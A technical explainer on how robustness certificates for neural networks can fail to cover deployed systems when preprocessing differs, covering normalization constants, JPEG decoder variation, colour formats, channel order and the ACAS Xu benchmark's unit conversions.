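# Preprocessing and tokenization mismatches between verified models and deployed pipelines

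## What a certificate covers and what the deployed system receives

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove facts about trained neural networks. Much of it responds to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to change a network's output, such as an image that gets a different label after a change too small for a person to notice. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot show that none exist. A certificate can do so within limits, because it is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with a stated error probability, that a model's output satisfies a property for every input in a given set.

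That set almost always consists of arrays of numbers, since a network computes on nothing else. A deployed system instead receives an input such as an image file or a typed sentence, which ordinary programs convert into an array. This conversion, called preprocessing, usually lies outside the proof. The preprocessing code used during verification may differ from the code in production. Preprocessing can also turn a small change in the file into a large change in the array, which attackers can exploit. A valid certificate may therefore protect the deployed system fully, partly or not at all.

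Let f be the network, which takes a tensor (an array of numbers with any number of dimensions) and outputs a label. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployed model as a composition of f with other functions before and after it, such as normalization and image resizing. The function before f is the preprocessing map, which converts a raw input x (the file or string as it arrives) to a tensor for the model. Let P be the version of this map used in verification and P′ the version used in production.

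### Measuring a perturbation

Suppose an image has three grey pixels with values 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If someone changes them to 103, 150 and 196, the perturbation is (3, 0, −4). Its l∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest single change, 4. Its l2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5. Its l0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of values that changed, 2. If the software first divides every value by 255, the l∞ norm of the same edit becomes 4/255 and the l2 norm becomes 5/255, but the l0 norm is still 2.

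A certified radius is the size of the largest perturbation that a certificate covers, and it can be interpreted only with its norm and units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of the field's annual competition, in which benchmarks use different pixel scales. One benchmark lets each value of a small colour photograph change by up to 1/255. Another, on traffic signs, has l∞ radii from 1 to 15, which make sense only on the 0–255 scale.

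The choice of norm matters more as images grow. With values between 0 and 1, an l2 perturbation of size 1.0 can move one value across the whole range, or 100 values by about 25 grey levels each. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, it moves each by about two-thirds of a grey level. An l2 radius of 1.0 therefore guarantees an l∞ radius of only about 0.0026. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove the general conversion and warn that an attacker who works in a different norm from the certificate's may find perturbations it does not cover.

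### Two kinds of certificate

Bound propagation is a deterministic method in which a verifier starts with a range for every input value and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value the network can produce. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) explain the arithmetic in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest a and largest b give the lowest result, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest a and smallest b give the highest, 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves this range unchanged. If the lowest possible final score for label c exceeds the highest possible score for every other label, the verifier has a certificate.

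Plain intervals lose track of how quantities depend on one another. Subtract the neuron above from an exact copy of itself and the true answer is always 0, yet interval arithmetic gives anything from −0.6 to 0.6. Tighter methods carry linear functions of the input through the network. Within a radius r of a central tensor z0, in the lp norm, a linear function a·z + b can reach at most

a·z0 + b + r‖a‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

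so the radius and the norm enter the calculation directly. When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier returns "unknown", which leaves open whether the property holds. Complete verifiers go on to split the problem into cases until they can settle each one, given enough time. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines this splitting with bound propagation.

Another deterministic method bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can increase the distance between two inputs. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this method to networks with billions of parameters.

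Randomized smoothing works by sampling. Take any classifier, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times over, and let the most frequent label be the answer. This vote is itself a classifier, the smoothed classifier g. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far its input can move before its answer can change. If the top label wins with probability at least pA and every other label has probability at most pB, then g keeps its label under every perturbation whose l2 norm is below

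R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Moving the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a small shift of a wide cloud leaves most of it where it was, so the vote cannot swing far. With σ = 0.25 and a top label that wins at least 97.7% of the time, the radius is about 0.5.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated pA from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure would return a radius too large for g. They reached 49% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *LipNeXt* objects that even this error rate is too high where security is critical, and that the method needs thousands of network runs per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified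 Robustness* (2026) describes a variant that certifies nearly ten times faster.

The guarantee applies only to g. If a team certifies g but saves time by deploying the underlying network without the noise and the vote, it has no certificate for the deployed network. From here on, f means whichever classifier the certificate covers.

### One photograph and one sentence

A phone saves a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels as a JPEG file. The file holds compressed frequency coefficients, from which a decoder reconstructs 36 million numbers, three for each pixel. A resize function shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Normalization then rescales each colour channel. With the constants that Cohen and colleagues applied to ImageNet, a red value of 200 becomes 200/255 = 0.784 and then (0.784 − 0.485)/0.229 = 1.31. The network computes a score for every label from the normalized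 tensor, and the label with the highest score is the prediction.

Verification usually starts at the normalized tensor, or one step earlier if the verified network has normalization as its first layer. One of the competition's largest benchmarks, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, starts at those 150,528 numbers, after decoding and resizing. A query in the standard language, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), places bounds on numbered elements of the input tensor, such as X[0,2] for row 0, column 2, and the network is stored in a separate file. The query covers decoding and resizing only if that file includes them.

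Suppose the system receives the sentence "The film was great" as 18 characters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into units from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each unit with its number, producing a sequence such as 12, 845, 31, 2207. The network looks up a vector for each number, computes on the vectors and returns the label "positive".

Token numbers are arbitrary, so tokens 845 and 846 need not be related. A small ball around a sequence of token numbers therefore has no useful meaning, and verifiers commonly start from vectors instead. The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, starts even later in the pipeline. Its designers generated variants of each sentence, converted them into vectors with a separate neural network called Sentence-BERT, and drew the smallest box around the results in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier must show that a small classifier gives the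 positive label everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the tokenizer or Sentence-BERT, and it does not by itself establish how a sentence outside the generated set will be classified. Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of separation between meaningful inputs and vectors the embedding gap.

### The inclusion condition

A robustness certificate around a tensor z0 has the form

for every tensor z with ‖z − z0‖ ≤ r, f(z) = c.

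For randomized smoothing, the inequality is strict and the statement includes an error probability. The label c is the one the classifier assigns to z0. Cullen and colleagues stress that this label may be wrong and that z0 may already come from an attacked image, because attacked inputs can have certificates too.

The people who run the system want a different statement:

for every raw input x in S, f(P′(x)) = c.

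Here S is the set of raw inputs they care about. It might contain every JPEG file that results from re-saving one photograph at high quality, or every string within one typing error of a given sentence. The certificate implies the deployed claim if

for every raw input x in S, ‖P′(x) − z0‖ ≤ r.

The inclusion condition is that production preprocessing must map every raw input of interest into the set of tensors that the certificate covers. If this condition is met, each P′(x) is one of the tensors z for which the proof already holds.

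If P′ maps even one x in S to a tensor outside the ball, the certificate alone cannot establish the deployed claim. A network could give label c everywhere inside the ball and a different label at that tensor, which would make the certificate true and the deployed claim false. Proving the claim would then require some further fact about f or P′.

### How the guarantee goes missing

The simplest failure is to read a radius in tensor units as if it were in pixel units. This can happen even when the software has no fault, P and P′ are identical, and the proof is correct. If the certified l∞ radius is 0.1 on normalized tensors, a change of 0.1 in a red pixel value, on the 0–1 scale, becomes 0.1/0.229 = 0.44 after normalization, more than four times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues avoided this confusion in most of their experiments by adding noise before normalization, so their radii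 are in ordinary pixel units. Those radii still apply to the array that enters the classifier, not to the JPEG file.

P and P′ can also differ, so that the same photograph produces a different tensor. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of inconsistencies between training and deployment, traces some of them to decoders that use different numerical shortcuts and to resize functions that have the same name but different implementations. Across more than 20 models, mismatches in preprocessing and inside the network lowered classification accuracy by up to 9.97%. The benchmark measured ordinary accuracy rather than certificates, but a certificate would have to cover the same changed tensors. A related problem affects the network itself. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proof about exact arithmetic does not carry over to the rounded arithmetic of the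 deployed network.

An attacker can break the inclusion condition even when P and P′ agree and the units are correct. Some resize functions read only a small share of the source pixels, so editing those pixels can replace most of the resized picture. In text, changing one character can alter several tokens. The edit looks minor in the file or string, but P′ maps the edited input far from z0. P maps it to the same distant tensor, so agreement between P and P′ gives no protection. The defender needs a bound on how far from z0 P′ can map any edited input the attacker can make.

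### How much radius survives a mismatch

Where the two versions of preprocessing differ by a known amount, part of the certificate can survive. Let f have a certificate of radius r around P(x), and suppose P(x) and P′(x) are never more than d apart, in the same norm and units, with d less than r. Take any tensor z within r − d of P′(x). By the triangle inequality,

‖z − P(x)‖ ≤ ‖z − P′(x)‖ + ‖P′(x) − P(x)‖ ≤ (r − d) + d = r.

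So z lies inside the original ball and f(z) = c. The certificate therefore still guarantees a radius of r − d around P′(x), the tensor that production computes. In general it guarantees no larger radius, because if the two tensors are exactly d apart, a step of more than r − d from P′(x), directly away from P(x), leaves the certified ball. Once d reaches r, no radius remains, and if P′(x) falls outside the ball, the certificate alone guarantees nothing, even for the unmodified photograph.

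How much the certified radius shrinks under this rule depends on the norm. Suppose two decoding libraries differ by one grey level in every value of a 224 by 224 colour image. In l∞, the distance d is 1/255, so a radius of 4/255 shrinks to 3/255 and remains useful. In l2, d is √150,528/255, or about 1.52, which leaves nothing of a radius of 1.0. If only a tenth of the values differ, the l2 distance is still about 0.48, and a radius of 0.5 shrinks to 0.02.

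The rule also requires d to be the true maximum over the inputs in question. The largest difference in a sample of test images may be smaller than that maximum.

A system that loses the guarantee may still behave correctly. The network may well give label c far outside the certified ball, and a conservative verifier often certifies a smaller region than the one where the label holds. Even the worst classification mismatch in the *SysNoise* benchmark reduced accuracy by about a tenth and left most predictions usable. When the inclusion condition fails, the deployed system may still be robust on S, but someone has to establish that by other means.

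## Pixel ranges and normalization

Normalization is usually the last step before an image enters the network. For a pixel value x between 0 and 255 in one colour channel, the standard formula is

z = (x/255 − m)/s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over the training images, on the 0–1 scale. For ImageNet the means are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Keras' *Normalization*, which documents this step in a popular deep-learning library, gives its purpose as a distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. Networks train more easily on inputs of that size. Training also fits the weights to these particular constants, so production has to use the same ones.

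### From a ball to a box or an ellipsoid

If a pixel value changes from x to x + δ, its normalized value z changes by δ/(255s), because the mean cancels. The mean therefore affects only where the certified region lies, and the standard deviation s sets its size.

After normalization, an l∞ bound of ε on 0–1 pixel values becomes ε/s in each channel, where s is the standard deviation used to normalize that channel. Because s differs between channels, the l∞ ball becomes a box with a different half-width for each colour. For ε = 8/255, a common choice in robustness research, the ImageNet standard deviations give half-widths of 0.137 for red, 0.140 for green and 0.139 for blue.

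An l2 ball becomes an ellipsoid. Write ζR, ζG and ζB for the changes to the tensor in the three channels. Each pixel change is s times the corresponding tensor change, so a pixel bound of ρ in l2 turns into

sR²‖ζR‖² + sG²‖ζG‖² + sB²‖ζB‖² ≤ ρ².

With ρ = 0.5 this ellipsoid reaches 2.18 from its centre along red, 2.23 along green and 2.22 along blue.

The gain of a preprocessing step is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a perturbation in a given norm. For normalization, the gain is 1 divided by the smallest standard deviation, which is 4.46 for ImageNet in both l∞ and l2. A certified radius of r on normalized tensors therefore guarantees a pixel radius of r/4.46.

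### One radius for three channels

A verifier that accepts a single l∞ radius for the whole tensor cannot represent the box exactly. If its user enters the red half-width, 0.137, the proof covers green changes only up to 0.137 × 0.224 × 255 = 7.8 grey levels. Since pixels in a file are whole numbers, the proof then guarantees a radius of only 7, not the claimed 8. Entering the largest half-width, 0.1401, covers the full radius of 8 in all three channels, but it also covers red changes up to 8.2 levels, which makes the proof a little harder than necessary.

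Confusing tensor units with pixel units causes a much larger error, since a radius of 8/255 on normalized tensors guarantees robustness to pixel changes of only 1.8 grey levels. Reading a pixel radius as a tensor radius has the opposite effect and understates the protection more than fourfold.

Published radii come in different units. Cohen and colleagues compared randomized smoothing with three earlier methods, each with its own preprocessing. One only divided pixels by 255 and another subtracted 0.5, and neither choice changes distances on the 0–1 scale. The third, by Wong and colleagues, divided every channel of CIFAR-10 images by 0.225. Its networks had l2 training radii of 0.157, 0.628 and 2.51. Multiplied by 0.225, these are almost exactly 9/255, 36/255 and 144/255 on the 0–1 scale. To make the comparison fair, Cohen and colleagues ran their own method with each competitor's preprocessing.

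### Noise before normalization

In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues kept σ and R in pixel units by adding noise to the 0–1 images and making normalization the first layer of the classifier. Their theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so the classifier can include this layer. A radius of 0.5 then means 127/255.

If the noise is added after normalization, the formula for R still holds but gives a radius in tensor units. A radius of 0.5 then guarantees only 0.112 in pixel units, or about 29/255. The task is also easier for the classifier, because noise with σ = 0.25 on the tensor corresponds to noise with σ of only about 0.056 on the pixels. A team could therefore report much higher accuracy "at radius 0.5" without having built a more robust model. Merging normalization into the first layer of the verified network lets deterministic verifiers work in pixel units too.

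### Clipping to valid pixel values

A perturbation of up to 8 grey levels can lower a red pixel from 252 to 244 but can raise it only to 255, the maximum. The usual remedy is to clip the interval from 244–260 to 244–255 before normalizing it, which gives a normalized interval of 2.06 to 2.25 instead of 2.06 to 2.33. Cordeiro and colleagues write the same robustness property in two specification languages, and both versions require every perturbed pixel to stay between 0 and 1.

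Clipping removes only images that the system can never receive, as long as no earlier step, such as resizing, produces values outside the valid pixel range. Without clipping, the verifier has to prove more than deployment requires, and it may return a counterexample with a pixel value of 260, which no ordinary image file can hold.

Pixel limits must be in the same units as the tensor they clip. On normalized ImageNet tensors, valid values run from −2.12 to 2.25 in red, −2.04 to 2.43 in green and −1.80 to 2.64 in blue. A script that clips the normalized tensor to 0–1 restricts red pixels to values between 124 and 182 on the 0–255 scale, so the verifier's proof does not cover most of the images in the intended set.

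### When production normalizes differently

Mistakes in normalization code can shift every value in the input tensor. The table shows how several of them change the red-channel values of black and white pixels for a network that expects ImageNet normalization.

| Production preprocessing | Black (0) | White (255) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −2.12 | 2.25 |
| Division by 255 omitted | −2.12 | 1,111 |
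| Division by 255 done twice | −2.12 | −2.10 |
| Mean and standard deviation applied twice | −11.37 | 7.70 |
| Scaling to [−1, 1], with m = s = 0.5 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation passed as a variance | −1.01 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10 constants | −2.43 | 2.51 |

Scaling to [−1, 1] suits networks trained with it, but here it moves the red value of a white pixel from 2.25 to 1.0. That shift is about nine times the 0.137 that an 8/255 certificate covers in either direction. The two formulas agree near the middle of the range, but only red values from 106 to 135 end up within 0.137 of the correct result. Almost any real photograph contains values outside that band, so its tensor falls outside the certified box.

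Dividing by 255 twice squeezes every photograph to within 1/255 of solid black on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. If the network has an 8/255 certificate around the all-black image, that certificate covers every photograph the faulty system receives and guarantees that they all get the same label.

This mistake is easy to make because some models contain their own preprocessing. A question on a course forum, *Normalization layer in EfficientNetB4 architecture*, points out that the Keras version of this image classifier begins with a rescaling layer followed by a normalization layer. A programmer who also rescales the images in the loading code rescales them twice. The classifiers of Cohen and colleagues carry a similar risk because they take pixels in the 0–1 range and use the mean and standard deviation to normalize them internally.

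The variance mistake comes from a difference between libraries. Keras takes a variance and divides by its square root, while PyTorch users commonly supply the standard deviation. In *Imagenet Standard Normalization/Standardization*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user found that the same three ImageNet numbers gave inputs from about −2.1 to 2.2 when treated as standard deviations and −1.0 to 1.1 when treated as variances, and asked which was correct. If production treats the standard deviations as variances, a change of 8/255 in a pixel's red value becomes 0.066 on the tensor instead of 0.137. The smaller perturbation doesn't help, because the mistake itself shifts the red value of a white pixel by 1.17.

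Constants from another dataset do less damage and are probably harder to notice. If a network expects ImageNet constants and production uses those for CIFAR-10, the normalized red value shifts by 0.27 for a white pixel and 0.31 for a black one. Both shifts are about twice the certified half-width, but the picture keeps its contrast and ordinary accuracy may fall only slightly. Unusual constants are harmless if verification and production use the same ones. Wong and colleagues normalized CIFAR-10 with the ImageNet means, and their certificates are valid for any system that does the same.

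### Feet, radians and the ACAS Xu networks

The same problem arises outside vision. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, verified a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. This version is the field's oldest benchmark and was still used in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Each of its 45 small networks receives the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five instructions, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

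*Reluplex* defines ten properties in feet, radians and feet per second. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The networks in the competition take normalized inputs, so someone has to convert the bounds. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the offset to subtract from each input and the number to divide the result by. *Examples*, in the documentation for the DNNV verification toolkit, applies the same constants to property 3.

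| Input | Bounds in property 3 | Offset | Divisor | Normalized bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Angle to intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | 0 | 2π | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Intruder's heading | 3.10 to π rad | 0 | 2π | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 650 | 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 600 | 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

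A single radius on these tensors corresponds to very different physical quantities. A change of 0.01 equals 603 feet of distance, 3.6 degrees of angle or 11 feet per second of the aircraft's own speed.

Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower. That distance is exactly 0.6 after normalization, which suggests that someone chose the bound in normalized units and converted it to feet. The score limit must be normalized too. With the offset of 7.51888 and divisor of 373.94992 in *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), 1,500 becomes 3.991. If the user leaves 1,500 in the query, the verifier checks a limit of about 561,000 on the original scale, and a successful proof gives almost no evidence that the property holds.

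MathWorks also warns that two versions of the networks exist. One takes physical units directly and the other needs rescaled inputs and outputs, so a query written for one version gives a meaningless result on the other.

The tutorial for Vehicle, a language for stating properties in physical units, contains a documented error of this kind. Its code computes each divisor as the largest permitted value minus the smallest. It sets the smallest own speed to 0 instead of 100, so it divides by 1,200, whereas MathWorks and DNNV divide by 1,100. The bounds of 980 and 1,200 feet per second become 0.275 and 0.458 instead of 0.3 and 0.5. Under the standard scaling, those values correspond to about 953 and 1,154 feet per second. A proof from this file would therefore not cover speeds between about 1,154 and 1,200 feet per second, which property 3 includes.

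The tutorial's run produces a counterexample with a stated speed of 980 feet per second. Under the standard scaling, the network received a speed of 953, which is outside the range that property 3 covers, so this input does not show that the property fails. The property may still fail, since the tutorial uses one of the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out when they tested property 3. Comments in the code also mislabel the distances and speeds as metric, when they are in feet.

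Verification tools can introduce errors even when the normalization constants are correct. *The CAISAR Platform* describes software that builds the conversion into the network file, so that users can write bounds in feet. Its developers ran the ACAS Xu properties in both normalized and physical units. One verifier, PyRAT, never gave contradictory results for the two forms, although it often timed out because of the extra operations. The Python interface to another verifier, Marabou, reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9 in physical units where none should exist. The developers found that the interface and the main Marabou program behaved inconsistently, and reported the problem to Marabou's maintainers.

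## Image decoding, colour conversion and array layout

Before normalizing a photograph, software must decode the file into pixel values and arrange them in the order the network requires. Two correct decoders can produce values that differ by a few grey levels, or by more at coloured edges. A program that misreads the colour format or the order of the values can produce a tensor far outside the certified ball, often without an error message.

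### How a JPEG decoder works

A JPEG encoder converts red, green and blue (RGB) into a brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, Cb and Cr, which measure how far a pixel's colour is shifted towards blue and red. It usually stores the colour channels at half the width and height, because people notice fine detail in brightness more than in colour. It then splits each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and expresses each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. Finally, it divides the strength of each pattern by a quantization factor, rounds the result and compresses the rounded values losslessly. The decoder reverses these steps.

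Entropy decoding is lossless, so every correct decoder recovers the same rounded numbers. *Know Your Library* (Beneš, Hofer and Böhme, 2022) compared 14 versions of libjpeg, which many image programs use, and found no differences at this stage. Multiplying by the quantization factors is also exact.

The inverse cosine transform then turns the strengths F[k,l] of a block back into 64 values:

f[m,n] = Σₖ Σₗ α(k) α(l) F[k,l] cos((2m+1)kπ/16) cos((2n+1)lπ/16),

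where k and l run from 0 to 7, α(0) = √(1/8) and every other α is 1/2. Software can only approximate this formula. The JPEG standard from ISO/IEC (1993) requires decoders to work "with appropriate accuracy", and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1995), the companion document on testing, leaves the choice of approximation to implementers. Suppose a block contains only the flat pattern, with strength 100. Each value is 100/8 = 12.5, and the decoder adds 128 to get 140.5. A minute difference in the arithmetic decides whether the pixel becomes 140 or 141. Fast versions of the transform make larger errors.

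Chroma upsampling enlarges Cb and Cr to full size. The reference decoder in ISO/IEC's tests stops before this step, so decoders can pass with different upsampling methods. The simple method copies each colour value to all the pixels it covers, and the smooth method blends neighbouring values. If Cr jumps from 128 to 228 along a row, copying gives the four pixels around the jump Cr values of 128, 128, 228 and 228, while blending with weights of three-quarters and one-quarter gives 128, 153, 203 and 228.

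Colour conversion comes last:

R = Y + 1.402(Cr − 128)
G = Y − 0.344(Cb − 128) − 0.714(Cr − 128)
B = Y + 1.772(Cb − 128)

The two middle pixels in the example get red values of 100 and 240 with copying, but 135 and 205 with blending. This 35-level difference far exceeds a certificate of 8/255, although shrinking the picture afterwards would average some of it away. The conversion also enlarges earlier errors by up to 2.77 times in l∞, because blue can differ by 2.77 levels when Y and Cb each differ by one.

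The transform formula also limits how much re-saving a file can change its pixels. At the highest quality setting, every quantization factor is 1, so rounding changes the strength of each of the 64 patterns by at most 0.5. The transform has a gain of 1 in l2 but 6.98 in l∞, because errors in all 64 patterns can add up at one pixel. Re-saving a greyscale picture at this setting therefore changes a pixel by at most 3.49 levels, or 3 after rounding, if the arithmetic is exact. An 8/255 certificate on the decoded pixels covers every such file. With quantization factors of 10, the bound is about 35 levels, so the certificate may not cover the re-saved file.

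### How much decoders differ in practice

Beneš and colleagues decoded 1,000 colour images with each version of libjpeg. At default settings, version 6b agreed with libjpeg-turbo, a faster library derived from it, but versions 7 to 9 returned different pixels for 990 of the images. Greyscale images showed no differences. According to the libjpeg-turbo documentation, the outputs differ because later versions of libjpeg enlarge the colour channels by another method. Under some settings, the 14 versions produced six different outputs.

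The median difference between the two groups is a root-mean-square error of 0.9 grey levels, which a person would hardly notice. On a 224 by 224 colour tensor, that is an l2 distance of about 1.4, which again exceeds a radius of 1.0. Some upgrades are nearly harmless. Versions 7 to 9 decoded only 267 images differently from 9a and later, and the difference was typically equivalent to changing a dozen of the 196,608 values by one level, an l2 distance of 0.014.

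Decoder settings matter as well as versions. According to jpeg-turbo's *Flags*, the documentation for one of its programming interfaces, libjpeg-turbo decodes with smooth upsampling and the accurate transform by default, but an option switches either to a faster method. In libjpeg 9e, switching to the fast transform changed 998 of the 1,000 colour images. Beneš and colleagues found no difference between libjpeg-turbo's results on an AMD chip and an Apple chip. On MIPS chips, however, the library's developers had to disable some of the specialized code because of accuracy problems.

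Changing the decoder usually has little effect on average accuracy. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced ImageNet-S, a forerunner of *SysNoise* that contains ImageNet pictures processed with different decoders and resize functions. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, scored 77.4% whether OpenCV, Pillow or FFmpeg decoded the images, and 78.1% with NVIDIA's DALI. In another experiment, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on Pillow's output fell from 76.4% to 75.3% when FFmpeg decoded the images. Training on a random mix of decoders removed almost all of the loss. The drop is hard to reconcile with the first result, in which Pillow and FFmpeg gave the same accuracy.

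Adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images, did not make networks less sensitive to the choice of decoder. Wang and colleagues went too far in concluding that decoder differences are not lp perturbations, because any two pixel arrays of the same shape have an l∞ and an l2 distance. A certificate with a large enough radius covers the difference, whatever caused it.

Average accuracy can stay similar while individual predictions change. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2021) used five mounted phones to photograph the same pictures on a screen in a darkened room, then ran one classifier on all the photos. Accuracy was similar across phones, at 59% to 64%, but for 14–17% of the pictures, the classifier was right about one phone's photo and wrong about another's.

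To find the causes, they varied one stage at a time and counted the images with such conflicting results:

| What varied | Images with conflicting results |
|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 9.66% |
| Software that converts raw sensor data into a picture | 14.11% |
| Phone that decodes and classifies identical JPEG files | 0.64% |

The conversion software stood in for the image signal processor, the chip that does this job in a phone. Cidon and colleagues attributed most of the instability to signal processing and compression. They traced the 0.64% to decoding, because two of the five phones in that test decoded the same JPEG files to different pixels than the other three did. The conflicts disappeared with PNG files, which store pixels losslessly.

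For a certificate meant to cover a given file, only the 0.64% reflects a difference between P and P′, because the other variation arises before the final file exists. A team that wants a guarantee about the photographed object regardless of which phone takes the picture has to include that variation in S, the set of raw inputs.

Decoders can also fail to decode a file. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky (2026), in *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders*, compared 12 Python decoders, mainly for speed. One rejected all 276 WhatsApp images that contained an empty table marker, and nine failed to return RGB for a valid JPEG with four colour components. If production responds to a failure by trying a second decoder, the tensor depends on which decoder succeeded, and a distance d measured between P and the first decoder does not apply to those files.

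### Colour formats in video

Video decoders often output brightness and colour channels in formats that programmers loosely call YUV. In full-range YUV, which JPEG uses, the brightness channel, Y, runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. Video commonly uses limited range, where black is 16 and white is 235. If software reads limited-range data as full-range, black comes out as 16 and white as 235, and only greys between 57 and 170 stay within 8 levels of their correct values. The opposite mistake turns everything below 16 black and everything above 235 white. It also stretches the values in between, and any perturbation of them, by a factor of 255/219, or about 1.16.

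The conversion formula also varies. High-definition video normally uses a red coefficient of 1.575 instead of 1.402. When Cr is 188, red is 94 levels above Y with the 1.575 coefficient and 84 levels above Y with 1.402. Grey pixels are unaffected, so a test on greyscale images would miss the fault.

Hardware decoders commonly use the NV12 format, which stores a full-size plane of Y values followed by a plane of half the width and height in which Cb and Cr values alternate. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes 3.1 million bytes in NV12 and 6.2 million in RGB. Converting NV12 to RGB requires an upsampling method, a range and a formula, and each may differ from the one in the verification code.

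NV21 stores Cr before Cb, the reverse of NV12. A pixel with Y = 150, Cb = 90 and Cr = 180 is orange, with RGB values of (223, 126, 83), but software that confuses the two formats turns it blue, with values of (97, 159, 242). Hardware may also pad each row to a convenient length, and code that ignores the padding produces a slanted image.

### Values in the wrong places

OpenCV's standard loading function returns colours in the order blue, green, red (BGR), while Pillow returns RGB. Suppose a team verifies a network on RGB images and production supplies BGR. Let T be the operation that swaps red and blue. For any two images u and v,

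‖T(u) − T(v)‖ = ‖u − v‖

in every lp norm, because T only rearranges the differences between them. Its gain is exactly 1, so a check on how much preprocessing enlarges perturbations finds nothing wrong.

The certificate does not hold in production because it covers a ball around x, while the deployed network requires one around T(x), the image with its red and blue channels swapped. For an orange pixel with RGB values of (200, 120, 40), an l∞ certificate of 8 levels covers red values from 192 to 208 and blue values from 32 to 48. In production, the network receives (40, 120, 200), which is 160 levels from the centre in both red and blue, or 20 times the radius. An attacker who changes the original pixel by up to 8 levels also moves the production pixel by up to 8 levels, within a ball that does not overlap the certified one. In l2, the swap moves this single pixel by √(160² + 160²)/255 =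 0.89, more than a radius of 0.5 allows for the entire image.

Swapping the red and blue channels before normalization doesn't change a grey pixel, because its red and blue values are equal. After ImageNet normalization, the swap changes even a black pixel, whose values are then −2.12 in red and −1.80 in blue. Each value shifts by 0.31, more than twice what an 8/255 certificate covers. As with normalization constants, the certificate holds if verification and production both use BGR.

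Array layout can go wrong in a similar way. Image libraries usually return values in the order height, width, channel, whereas PyTorch's image networks expect channel, height, width. The correct conversion, a transpose, moves each value to its new position. A reshape only relabels the dimensions and keeps the old sequence. For a picture of four pixels that sequence is

R1 G1 B1 R2 G2 B2 R3 G3 B3 R4 G4 B4,

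and after a reshape the network receives R1, G1, B1 and R2 as its red channel. In a 224 by 224 picture, the red channel would contain all three colours from the top third of the image. The array has the expected shape, so the program runs normally. A reshape also preserves every distance between images, but it moves the centre far from the certified one.

Orientation handling can also displace pixel values. Phones often save a picture as the sensor recorded it and add an EXIF metadata tag that specifies how to rotate it. OpenCV's standard image-loading function applies the tag by default, while Pillow leaves this to the programmer. If only one of P and P′ applies the tag, production may classify a sideways picture that the certificate does not cover. An attacker can also change the tag without editing any stored pixels. A system that applies tags will then rotate the picture, and a certificate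 for small pixel changes does not cover that rotation.

### Values with the wrong meaning

A colour profile embedded in an image file specifies which colours the pixel values represent. Many phones save photographs in Display P3, which includes more vivid colours than sRGB, the usual standard on the web. The strongest sRGB red, (255, 0, 0), is about (234, 51, 35) in Display P3. A program that ignores the profile passes on the Display P3 values as if they were sRGB, so the green value is about 51 instead of 0. When the 3.2 beta of libjpeg-turbo turns a JPEG file into a PNG, it copies the profile by default but does not convert the colours, so a later program still has to apply the profile.

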